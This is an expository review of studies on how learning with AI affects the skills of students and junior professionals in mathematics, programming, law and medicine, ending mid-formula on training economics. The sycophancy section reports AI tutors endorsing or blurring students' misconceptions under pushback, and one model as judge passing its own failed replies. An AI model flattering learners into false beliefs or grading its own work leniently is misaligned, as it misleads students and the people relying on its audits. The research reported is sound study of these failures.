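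The researchers then checked whether students answered correctly on this test, which American colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. The software bases most questions on the student's earlier answers but picks about one in thirty at random, and the researchers used only those. The odds of a correct answer on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% in supervised sittings and rose by 85% in unsupervised ones.

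Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For students who used to get 60% of word problems right, a 25% fall in the odds would mean about 53% right, and an 85% rise would mean about 74%. A college that looked only at unsupervised results would think its new students had become much better at word problems, even though their unaided performance had fallen. The Turkish trial found the same kind of gap between practice and exam marks, but this one is national and did not come from an experiment.

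The rise in unsupervised scores is hard to explain without AI, but it mainly shows that students use AI during those tests. The fall in supervised scores could have a different cause, such as weaker teaching of word problems during the pandemic. The data on test answers begin in the third quarter of 2020, so all the data from before ChatGPT come from the pandemic or its aftermath. The researchers checked that scores on the two kinds of problem had been moving in parallel before ChatGPT, which makes other causes less likely, but two years is a short time for seeing a trend.

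The supervised result is also based on only 6,698 answers, and the fall in the odds could be from 2% to 44%. The study-time figures come from a different set of students, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone used AI. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, so they had access to data that outsiders lack and an interest in the platform's future. Their result strengthens the evidence from the trials that found losses, because it comes from students who used AI in their own way for almost three years.

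### Whether these learners could find the AI's errors

None of these researchers asked learners to find mistakes in an AI's work, and in several of the trials the AI made none. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the solution to every problem, Wu and colleagues made their simulated assistant always correct, and Asher and colleagues gave their tutor the correct equation. This let them study help without having to account for bad help, but it also meant that their participants had no AI errors to absorb.

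Students in Li and colleagues' trial used AI that sometimes made mistakes. When the researchers asked how to improve the tools, about one in ten of those who answered wanted more accurate responses. Some students had therefore noticed errors, and had perhaps learned where the tools were weak. The exams tested knowledge of the subject, so students would have earned no extra marks for being good at spotting the AI's mistakes.

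Unaided scores are some evidence of how well students can check an AI's work. A student who can set up the equation for a fence can check the AI's equation against her own. If she can't, she has to rely on whether the AI's version looks reasonable. The students who lost skill in these trials would therefore probably miss more errors. But someone can also recognise a wrong answer without being able to produce the right one, for instance by noticing that it gives a negative length, so we can't calculate the rise in missed errors from a 17% fall in exam marks.

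Exam marks also can't show whether a student's errors overlap with the AI's, as Ben's did in the worked example. To find out, researchers would have to give ChatGPT the same questions and check whether students who learned from it were more likely than students who learned from textbooks to miss the ones it got wrong. None of these teams reported doing that.

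## What junior professionals learn when they work with AI

Students have time set aside for learning, but junior programmers and lawyers learn mostly by finishing work that somebody is waiting for. If AI can finish that work, they have less reason to struggle with it first. A few research teams have tested working professionals in sessions as short as an hour and projects as long as three months, and one researcher has followed programmers for years.

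### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who used the programming language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Each person had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks: writing a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and fetching records when some might be missing. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete, correct solution if asked.

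Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions asked them to find errors in code, explain what a piece of code does and answer questions about Trio's main ideas. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code. They left out questions that required writing code because syntax errors are easy to fix with a web search.

The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The headline figure of 17% is therefore the gap in percentage points, and the AI group's score was about a quarter lower in relative terms. The 17% drop among the Turkish pupils was relative, so the programmers' drop was proportionally larger. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had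 no obvious commercial interest in this result.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily have been chance. But four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. A manager with a deadline might reasonably care more about finishing on time than about the quiz.

The programmers without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them. Some of these errors were useful because fixing them required understanding concepts that were on the quiz. For example, a programmer might call a function and pass Trio the result, when Trio needs the function itself in order to schedule it. To fix this, she has to understand how Trio starts tasks. The gap between the groups' quiz scores was widest on the questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin had not planned that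 comparison, but it fits their explanation that people learn to debug by fixing errors themselves.

### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
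| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. These averages fit the middle position, which would predict that AI did no harm to people who kept thinking, but they don't prove it.

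But these programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the largest pattern of use had only seven people. As in the student trials, the high scorers may have been stronger from the start. That can't fully explain the results, because the AI group as a whole did worse than the comparison group, so AI must have lowered some people's scores, though the trial can't show whose. For example, if the twelve high scorers were the stronger programmers and would have averaged 80% without AI, they lost 11 points, and the other twelve, who would have averaged 54%, lost 21.

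Within the AI group, people who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it in, so not all extra effort seems to help. Again, people chose for themselves whether to type or paste, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half of each group had been coding for at least seven years, and only two people in each group had three years' experience or less. They resemble Fan's experienced engineer, who becomes a learner again when she meets an unfamiliar tool. The comparison group did better at every level of experience. But a veteran who learns Trio badly can still rely on everything else she knows about code, and the trial included no one who had learned every tool with AI and so had no such knowledge to rely on.

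The session took about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. Participants earned a flat fee of $150 and were told to work as fast as they could, so they had little reason to remember Trio a month later. On the other hand, the assistant only answered questions in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect bigger losses with AI agents that write whole programs and require less of the user. Some participants said afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

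The pilot studies show that keeping a group of trainees away from AI would be hard. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin gave stricter warnings in the second, but about 25% still used it. They got reliable results only after they moved to another recruitment platform and recorded participants' screens.

### Three months in patent firms

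Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* describes a longer trial by the MIT economist David Autor and six Google researchers. They gave an AI drafting tool to some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Their plan, recorded in the AEA RCT Registry as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, was for junior and expert lawyers to draft parts of patents and criticise existing drafts, then repeat the tasks three months later. The markers did not know who had used AI.

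AI improved the lawyers' drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after ninety. The newsletter The Signal reports that junior lawyers improved most. At the end, the lawyers reviewed a patent application without AI, which is the more important test for a future reviewer. A reviewer has to notice, for instance, that a claim covers more than the client invented, or that a well-written sentence describes the technology incorrectly.

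On this test, lawyers who had worked with AI scored 0.32 SD higher than those who had not. Nearly all of that gain came from lawyers with at least seven years' experience, who scored 0.45 SD higher, enough to put an average senior lawyer above about two thirds of peers who had not worked with AI. Junior lawyers who had worked with AI scored no higher on average than juniors who had not, but more of them did well and more did badly.

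The juniors did not get worse on average, which counts against the fear that using AI at work stops skill from forming, at least over three months. But a partner who saw only their AI-assisted drafts would have thought they were improving faster than anyone, when some were apparently falling behind. Autor and his colleagues suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before AI help turns into lasting skill. If they are right, the result is worrying for an AI-taught cohort, because the senior lawyers built their foundation over years of work that began before these tools existed. A three-month trial can't show whether the juniors will eventually build one too.

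Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the trial. If they were evenly divided among the groups, there were only about 23 juniors with AI and 23 without, so a few unusual people could have produced the wider spread. Google paid for the research, the firms already did patent work for Google, and no journal has yet reviewed the paper. *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta, adds that the time savings were the lawyers' own estimates. They reported saving about ten minutes on a task that normally took 112, and by the ninetieth day the saving was no longer statistically clear.

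In a trial at the University of Minnesota, around a hundred upper-year law students summarised a set of legal materials, some with AI and some without. They then all applied the materials to a client's problem without AI. The researchers had expected the students who had used AI to do worse on this second task, but they did better. In the National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*, the researchers suggest that good early work makes the next step easier. That is useful in a law firm, but the result may show that these students had a better summary to build on, not that they reasoned better.

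In the last stage, all the students revised their own memos with AI. Weak memos improved, while strong ones often got worse. Some of this would happen without AI, because students who do unusually well once tend to do less well the next time. No group revised without AI, so it is unclear how much of the change AI caused. If AI did cause part of the decline, some able students accepted changes they should have rejected, which is the most important failure in a reviewer.

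The most encouraging workplace evidence comes from call centres. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a study in which staff who had worked with an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before it was introduced. Some of that improvement may come from the extra months they had spent in the job by then.

### Programmers who compete with and without AI

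Yao's own research follows people for much longer. Fan found only two datasets that cover very large numbers of learners and also record how well they do. One is the ALEKS mathematics data, and the other comes from Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on puzzles and compete for a rating that measures their standing against other users.

Yao, a marketing professor at Washington University in St. Louis, distinguishes two ways of practising with AI. A *substitute* user lets the AI solve a programming puzzle, while a *complement* user solves it herself and asks the AI for hints, explanations or checks. Both may submit the same correct program. Yao points out that junior patent lawyers with AI matched the seniors in Autor's trial, so good output doesn't reveal which kind of user produced it.

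He puts the idea into a small model in which skill, L(e, a), depends on effort e and AI use a. More effort builds more skill, and AI increases the skill gained from that effort. But L(0, a) = 0, so someone who makes no effort builds no skill, however much AI she uses. This last assumption is too strong, since people learn something from reading a good solution, but it makes the logic clear.

The model also explains why an exam without AI might matter. Practice has a cost, κ, and passing the exam has a value, V. A learner will practise if

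V × (her chance of passing if she practises) > κ

A student who would spend 100 hours to get a credential will practise for 40 hours if that gives her a better than 40% chance of passing. She can skip the practice if the exam allows AI or employers accept AI-assisted work.

To test this, Yao followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces doesn't prevent people from using AI when they practise. Some of these users also reached the supervised finals of two contests that don't allow AI, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI).

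Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in people's practice records. Someone who submits an AI's solution will often be right on the first attempt. If the solution fails, she may not resubmit quickly, because she has to debug code she didn't write. Yao combined first-time successes, attempts per puzzle and quick retries into a single score. A careful programmer who thinks for longer before submitting could also get a high score.

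His own checks show that the score measures more than AI use. People who began competing between 2019 and the middle of 2021, before the coding assistant GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT came out, practiced in much the same way as people who began later did at the same career stage. The later group also differed most from the earliest users on fairly hard puzzles, where AI should have been least able to give a correct answer on the first try.

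With that caution, a score one standard deviation higher after ChatGPT's release was linked to 18 fewer rating points gained, about 6% of the average gain, among people who never reached the finals. The link was six times as strong among people who began competing after Copilot's launch as among those who had begun by 2018. Yao found no reliable link between the score and rating gains among finalists.

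At the ICPC finals the pattern reversed. Among people who had begun competing after Copilot came out, those whose practice had shifted most towards AI-like habits did slightly better without AI. A shift of one standard deviation was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved than the same shift in people who had started by 2018. The average team solved 4.8. This result rests on only 67 people, and each person's score was that of their three-person team. The IOI results pointed the same way but were too uncertain to add much.

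Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds had already removed the substitute users, so the finalists with AI-like habits were mostly complement users. If so, an employer can't tell from practice records alone whether someone has learned to program. A record full of first-time successes may come from a strong programmer with a good tutor or from someone who can't program without AI. An employer can tell them apart with a supervised test that doesn't allow AI.

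Finalists also have coaches, teammates and carefully chosen practice problems, which could protect their skill however they use AI. They were more likely than other users to stop practising on Codeforces, and when Yao included less active people, finalists with AI-like habits also gained less. He calls the difference between the two groups suggestive.

He also can't tell whether the contests made people practise or only picked out those who would have practised anyway. A supervised exam modelled on the contests would produce more people who can check AI if it made trainees work harder. If it only sorted them, it would show the profession which trainees can check AI without adding to their number.

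The users who started after Copilot come closest in this research to an AI-taught cohort, because AI tools were available throughout their competitive careers of up to about four years. But they are far from typical juniors, since they practise difficult puzzles for fun or prestige, and many had presumably learned to program before they entered a contest. Contests also reward writing programs, so a high rating is only indirect evidence that someone can find faults in AI-written programs.

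### Medical trainees

Medicine, where the idea of never-skilling arose, has weaker evidence on trainees than programming or law. To measure never-skilling, researchers would have to test trainees who learned with AI against trainees who learned without it, with both groups working unaided. The results discussed earlier, from radiology residents and advanced medical students, don't come from such a comparison.

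Robotic surgery is an older example of how trainees can lose practice. In conventional surgery, a trainee works beside the surgeon and gradually takes over parts of the operation. Yao cites 2019 research by Beane on what happened when surgeons began to operate from a console. They needed trainees less, which unintentionally reduced the trainees' practice. The approved ways of learning stopped working, and some trainees found their own. However, surgical robots don't make diagnoses, and this research provides little evidence about whether a trainee would absorb an AI's judgement.

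Yao also describes research by Jussupow and colleagues (2021) in which both novice physicians and experienced radiologists made more wrong diagnoses with wrong AI advice than with no advice, often because they did not monitor their own reasoning or the system closely enough. In a separate study, experienced mammogram readers were similarly vulnerable. Neither study compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained without it.

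The Polish colonoscopy study (2025) found a fall in detection rates among experienced doctors, so this would be deskilling. The study doesn't show whether someone who trained with the software would ever reach those doctors' earlier rate.

Yao suspects that medical licensing exams and bar exams, which are supervised, could separate substitute from complement users as the programming contests seem to. Two differences from the contests may help. A doctor can't practise without a licence, so in Yao's model V is very large and nearly every student has a reason to do the work. Candidates can also resit, so those who relied too much on AI have a chance to recover. But students will prepare for what the exam tests. A written exam could catch a student who never learned to reason towards a diagnosis, though it would probably be much less likely to catch one who can't find a nodule on a scan without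 the software's marks.

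## Whether learners take on the AI's own mistakes

The trials of students and junior professionals did not compare people's mistakes with the AI's. To find out whether learners lose independence, researchers need an AI whose mistakes they know in advance, people who have worked with it, and a test without AI that includes the cases the AI gets wrong. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, psychologists then at Deusto University in Bilbao, designed a small task that meets these conditions. They and their colleagues have run it with more than a thousand people.

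### An invented disease

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose "Lindsay syndrome", a disease they had invented so that nobody would have prior knowledge of it. Each patient's tissue sample was a square of 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow. A sample was positive if most of its cells were dark or, for half the participants, if most were light. The share of dark cells ranged from 20% to 80%, so some samples were obvious and others needed a careful look.

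In the second of three experiments, 199 adults recruited online each judged 60 samples. Half of them saw a label from a simulated AI system above every sample. The AI labeled 50 samples correctly but wrongly labeled the other ten, in which 40% of the cells were dark, as positive. Unlike the blind spot in the worked example, this one was visible to anyone who looked closely. While the AI was on, participants who saw its labels misjudged 35% of these ten samples, compared with 6% for those who worked alone.

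Vicente and Matute then switched the AI off, and everyone judged 25 more samples. People who had worked without the AI misjudged 5% of the samples in the blind spot, and people who had worked with it misjudged 18%. Both groups were almost perfect on the other samples that had a right answer. In five of the 25 samples, exactly half the cells were dark, so the rule gave no answer. People who had worked with the AI called 58% of these positive, and the others 43%.

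One explanation is that people moved the boundary between healthy and sick. The instructions put it at half the cells, but someone who sees ten samples with 40% dark cells labelled positive may conclude that 40% is enough. When she works alone, she will then call samples with 40% or 50% dark cells positive and samples with 30% negative. This is roughly the pattern in the results, and Vicente and Matute also suspect that people learned a new criterion from the AI. They considered a simpler explanation, that people who have relied on AI need time to start looking carefully again. Carelessness could explain errors on the 40% samples, but it would not make people favour "positive" on the half-dark samples, which have no right answer.

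The third experiment tested whether working alone first protects people from the AI's mistakes. The 197 participants each judged 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it. Those who began with the AI misjudged 37% of the blind-spot samples while using it and still misjudged 33% without it. Those who began alone misjudged only 7%, but their rate rose to 37% when the AI came on. Having just shown that they could do the task alone did not stop them from following the AI's wrong labels.

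This result counts somewhat against the idea that trainees will be safe with AI once they have learned the basics without it. But forty samples are much less preparation than two years of medical school. The experiment also ended with the AI still on, so it can't show whether the people who began alone would have kept making the AI's error without it.

Many participants who used the AI said they had noticed errors, 58% in the second experiment and 81% in the third. In the second experiment, the error rate in the blind spot while the AI was on averaged 35%, with a standard deviation of 39 points, which suggests that many people copied almost none of the wrong labels and some copied nearly all of them. If professionals differ as much, an AI-taught cohort would still include some independent reviewers, but their colleagues would need a way to identify them.

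### Medical students

Medical students might be more careful than online volunteers with a task that looks like diagnosis. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, gave the same task to 86 first-year and third-year medical students. Half judged 60 samples with the AI, and then everyone judged 25 alone.

The medical students followed the AI as readily as the online volunteers had. They misjudged 35% of the blind-spot samples with the AI and 26% after it was turned off, while students who never had it misjudged 1% both times. On the other samples, the AI helped a little, both during use and afterward. When working alone, students who had used it made almost no errors, while the comparison group misjudged 2%.

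These students resemble Carla, who was better than Anna on ordinary cases but let more errors through. Suppose they reviewed the same AI on the 20 unaided samples that had a right answer, and approved a label whenever they would have chosen it themselves. The AI would be wrong on five of the 20. The students it had taught would misjudge only about 6.5% of the samples overall but would miss 26% of the AI's errors. Their coincident-failure ratio would be about 4, the highest possible when a quarter of the cases are in the blind spot. The comparison group's ratio would be about 0.6. Both ratios are rough because the published error rates are rounded to whole percentages, but the gap is far too wide for rounding to explain.

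Students who made the most errors in the blind spot also rated the AI as most helpful. A medical school that chose its software by asking students what had helped them would therefore have missed this problem or drawn the wrong conclusion.

### What a warning changes

The simplest remedy would be to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments. Each had 60 samples that most participants judged with the AI and 25 that everyone judged alone. In the first, the researchers told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave a third group no figure. In the other two, some adults recruited online read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make errors, and others read no warning.

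The table gives the share of blind-spot samples that each group misjudged. The figures for the second experiment average two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What people were told | With the AI on | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 175 students | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second, 198 adults | No warning | 30% | 28% |
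| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third, 243 adults | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | General warning, but never had AI | 4% | 6% |

People who were warned did better in every comparison, but the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than it looks in the table. In the first experiment, the difference between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure was statistically reliable only in the second half of the assisted phase, and the gap after the AI was turned off could have been chance. In the second experiment, the warning roughly halved the errors, and this result was reliable across the two phases combined.

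The third experiment had a comparison group that never saw AI advice. While the AI was on, the warning made almost no difference, and both groups that used the AI made many more errors than the comparison group. After the AI was turned off, the unwarned group still made reliably more errors than the comparison group. The warned group fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that the warning stopped people from reproducing the AI's error, but the results would also fit a warning that removed only about half of the effect.

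Warnings also had no detectable effect on how people judged the half-dark, half-light samples in the first two experiments. People who had read a warning leaned towards the AI's side on these samples about as often as people who had not.

A warning of this kind gives people reason to doubt the AI but doesn't identify which of its answers to doubt. In the first experiment, the people given no figure made the best estimate of how often the AI was wrong (22%, when the true rate was 17%), but they copied its wrong labels most often. Nearly everyone would presumably have labeled the samples with 40% dark cells correctly if warned that the AI misreads them, but a developer can give that warning only after finding the blind spot.

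### From fourteen minutes to a career

The experiments could overstate the danger. The sessions in the 2026 experiments took about 14 minutes, and the unaided phase began straight after the assisted one. Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that biased advice can influence people in the long term, but their experiments did not test anyone even a day later. The medical students got no feedback on whether their answers were right, whereas a trainee will sometimes see a biopsy result or hear from a colleague who disagrees. The AI was wrong on one sample in six, always in the same recognisable way. A current AI tutor on introductory material probably makes mistakes much less often and in a less consistent pattern.

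The experiments could also understate the effect. Participants knew the correct rule before they worked with the AI, and they could see from the sample that the label was wrong. The radiologist who learned that a nodule behind the heart was nothing to worry about had no such rule, because the software's marks were part of how she learned what a nodule looks like. She also saw the error for years. The experiments therefore show that people can pick up an AI's systematic error and carry it into unaided work, but not how often real trainees do so.

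### People who answered first

In the Bilbao task, people saw the AI's label above the sample while they decided. One proposed safeguard is for trainees to record their own answer before they see the AI's. Participants in the first experiment of *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) did this throughout, and their judgement still drifted.

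Glickman and Sharot first showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition system on these answers. It answered "sad" for 65% of new sets, amplifying people's slight bias.

Fifty other people then did the task, at first alone, and they showed no overall tendency either way. For the next 300 sets, each person answered, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Before seeing the AI's answer to each set, they said "sad" 51% of the time in the first block of sets and 61% in the last. They could not have been copying answers they had not yet seen, so they had learned to judge faces as the AI did.

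This limits what answering first can do. A trainee who answers first judges each scan without being influenced by the AI's verdict on it. But she sees the verdict afterwards, and it works as feedback on her answer, so over many scans her first answers may move towards the AI's. A supervisor who compared her answers with the AI's each month might take growing agreement as progress.

Learning from an AI could also improve people's judgment. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was going right, again before they saw an algorithm's estimate. An accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points pulled their own estimates up by about two points. So people improve with a good AI by the same process that makes them worse with a biased one. Vicente and colleagues cite the well-known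 finding that professional-level play in the board game Go became more accurate and more creative after the program AlphaGo appeared.

Glickman and Sharot also tested an algorithm whose errors were as large as the biased one's but went in random directions, and it did not bias people's estimates. Students can learn a mistake that an AI tutor makes every time, while scattered mistakes may confuse them without teaching them anything false. A school that wants to protect its students' independence should therefore pay more attention to how consistent an AI's errors are than to how many there are.

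People believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

The researchers repeated the faces experiment with human partners in place of the AI, and people's answers did not drift. Participants changed their answer in 33% of cases where an AI disagreed with them, but in only 11% of cases where another person did. In two further versions, answers drifted by about five points, both when participants believed their AI partner was a person and when they believed their human partners were an AI. So the AI's reputation and its consistency both seem to matter. Young professionals who think of AI as a fallible colleague might pick up less of its bias, but probably still some.

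These experiments measured drift while the AI was still answering, so they can't show how long it lasts after the AI is removed. The effect in the dot task was also small, although it reached five points when another 50 people worked for longer with only the biased algorithm.

A similar drift may occur in hospitals. Kwong and colleagues (2024) reported a case in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. According to Vicente and Matute, Kwong's team believes the clinicians intuitively guessed the criteria behind the predictions and adopted them. A single case can't establish that the model caused the change. If the model did cause it, doctors who have already qualified can lose independence too, and a hospital that uses its pre-AI experts as an independent baseline should ask how long they have worked with the system they are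 checking, as well as when they trained.

### Examples and explanations

Much of what an AI-taught cohort learns from AI will come through examples, such as practice cases or model answers, rather than advice on decisions. Glickman and Sharot studied examples from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced White men 85% of the time, though men of all races make up only 44% of financial managers in the United States.

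One hundred people looked at sets of six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Some then saw the AI's pictures of financial managers, and others saw abstract patterns. When they repeated the task, those who had seen the AI's pictures chose White men more often than before, while those who had seen the patterns did not.

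Each of those pictures was plausible individually, since some financial managers do look like that, but the proportions were wrong. Suppose an AI writes a hundred practice cases of heart attack, and ninety of them are about men with crushing chest pain. A lecturer who checks each case for false statements will approve all hundred, and her students may still learn to overlook women who come in with nausea and a sore jaw. To find the problem, she would have to count the cases of each kind and compare the totals with records of real patients. If the same AI later drafts reports on such patients and underrates the same symptoms, the students will be poorly prepared to correct it.

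The evidence on explanations is less direct, because none of the experiments described so far gave people a wrong explanation and tested them afterwards. The labels in the Bilbao task came with no reasons, so people don't need an explanation to absorb an error. There is more research on whether explanations help people reject wrong advice at the time, and Vicente and Matute describe the results as mixed. Some studies found that explanations made people rely less on the AI, others found that they made people rely on it more, and a recent meta-analysis found no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

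For a learner, a wrong explanation could be either better or worse than a wrong answer alone. If a chatbot tells a law student that a claim is out of time because the limitation period runs from the date of the contract, she can look up that rule. If she doesn't, she may learn the wrong rule and apply it to other contracts, whereas a wrong answer with no explanation would have misled her about only one client.

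### Tutors that agree with the learner

An AI tutor can also leave a student with a false belief she already held. A student might think that a moving object needs a constant push to keep moving. If the tutor corrects her and she objects, citing her notes, a sycophantic tutor may agree with her. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, measured how often this happens.

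Researchers collected 360 misconceptions in six subjects, from mathematics to economics, and wrote short scripted dialogues around each. An imaginary student states the misconception and the tutor responds. The student then pushes back by appealing to her notes or teacher, asking not to be told she is wrong, or using advanced jargon that doesn't apply at her level. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as tutors. Each model endorsed the misconception or blurred the correction in about 14% of its replies to the pushback.

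GPT-5.2 gave way most often when the student asked not to be told she was wrong (18%) or appealed to her notes (17%), and less often when she used jargon (8%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way most often when she used jargon (18%) and least often when she asked not to be told she was wrong (9%).

These rates depend on who does the marking, because gently correcting a learner can look like politely giving in. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also served as judges. GPT-5.2 passed all of its own replies, including 322 that the final scoring, after human review, counted as failures. It was almost as lenient with the other model, so the cause seems to be a low standard more than favouritism. Still, a school that asked GPT-5.2 to audit its own tutoring would have found nothing wrong. The researchers also reread 98 replies that both judges had passed and decided that ten were failures. If that proportion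 held for all such replies, the true failure rate would be above 20%.

No students took part, so the study can't show whether a real learner would keep the misconception, and the rates may differ in newer models. Unlike in the Bilbao experiments, the false belief starts with the student, and different students will bring different ones, so agreeable tutors would not make a cohort's errors more alike. Those errors would not necessarily match the AI's either. When the AI drafts a report without pressure, it may get the physics right, and the student who holds the misconception will wrongly object. The danger is that she argues with the assistant and it gives way again, turning a correct report into a wrong one that she has approved.

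### One teacher for everybody

Before AI, a profession's members learned from thousands of teachers, each with their own mistakes. The members were never fully independent of one another, but a doctor who had picked up an odd belief from her first supervisor would eventually work with someone who had not. When the two disagreed about a patient, they had a reason to look again. If one AI system had taught them both, they might agree on a wrong diagnosis and not look again.

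The medical students' results illustrate the difference. Suppose everyone in a profession learned from one AI system and now reviews its work, and each reviewer misses 26% of its blind-spot errors, as the students would. If two reviewers check each case separately, both will miss the error about once in 15 cases. Now suppose that ten AI systems with different blind spots each taught a tenth of the profession. A randomly chosen reviewer has a one in ten chance of having learned from the system she is checking. She misses 26% of its blind-spot errors if she did and 1% if she did not, which averages 3.5%. Two such reviewers will both miss the error about once in 800 cases.

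A profession could protect itself against shared errors by having its members learn from different AI systems, but only if those systems make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Ten tutors from ten companies may therefore provide only as much variety as two or three independent ones, and less as the models improve. Better models also make fewer errors, so the total number that get past reviewers need not rise. But a larger share of the remaining errors would be ones that AI-taught reviewers also make, whichever tutor they used.

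The next generation of AI may learn from these reviewers' judgements. Glickman and Sharot found that their image-recognition system exaggerated people's tendency to answer "sad" because people's answers were inconsistent. When they trained it on accurate labels with a 3% tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the 3% tilt. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "sad" every time, because the labels contained no other pattern to learn and always giving the slightly more common answer produced the fewest errors. In a field where experts often disagree, an AI trained on their opinions could therefore turn a slight shared leaning into a firm rule and pass it on to the people whose opinions will train the next AI. Glickman and Sharot ran this loop only once, from people to AI and back to people, so their study doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing or level off.

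If somebody discovers that a shared AI tutor has been teaching an error, the company can correct the tutor and tell every school that used it which cases to teach again. Mistakes passed on by thousands of retired supervisors can't be corrected this way. But an error is harder to find when the same tutor has taught everyone.

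## Whether apprenticeship survives when AI does the junior work

A trainee who has picked up a mistake from an AI can unlearn it if an experienced colleague reads her work and points it out. In law, medicine and software, this mostly happens because juniors do routine work that a senior has to check before it goes out. If AI does the routine work, the senior checks the AI's output instead, and the junior may never find out what she would have got wrong.

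### What a bug fix teaches

Suppose an online shop shows the wrong delivery date to some customers who order late at night. A senior developer gives the problem to a junior. She finds the line that calculates the date, adds a day for late orders, and gets the right date on her test order. The senior reads her change and notices that customers abroad will still get wrong dates, because the program uses the shop's clock instead of the customer's. He explains this, she rewrites the fix, and it goes live two days after the first complaint.

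The junior now knows that a change can pass its test and still be wrong, and she knows one way this happens. When she reviews a similar change by an AI years later, she will have a reason to ask which clock it uses. Help Net Security's *AI took more than junior developer jobs and the bill comes later* describes the alternative, in which someone reports the bug to an AI model and the patch is in place before lunch. Even if that patch is perfect, the junior has not attempted a fix and had someone explain why it failed.

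Some evidence suggests that working near people who can correct you builds skill. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, cites research by Emanuel and colleagues on a large company that closed its offices and later called staff back. Younger engineers received more feedback when they sat with experienced colleagues, and they later wrote better code. Other firms were also more likely to hire them away, which is good for the engineers but gives their employer a reason not to train them.

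### How junior work pays for training

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms won't pay to teach skills that employees can take elsewhere, because a rival can hire the trained person without paying for the training. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that professional firms got around this by billing clients for trainees' work. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, or $0.8 million to $1.2 million over a 2,000-hour year. The client needs the review anyway, so the firm recovers the cost of training before the lawyer is experienced enough to leave.

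Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model what happens to this bargain when AI can do the basic work. They find that a career remains at least as profitable for the firm as before if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.718) times as much as a beginner who can only just outperform the AI.

Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces work worth X a year, and she and the firm both discount future income at a rate r. During training, the firm keeps what she produces. She can leave at any time and keep what she produces from then on, so the firm has to hold back some of its knowledge to give her a reason to stay. Leaving with the skill to produce x a year is worth x/r to her. Staying until training ends in year T is worth X/r, discounted for the years she still has to wait. The most the firm can have taught her by year t is therefore:

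x(t) = X × e^(−r(T − t))

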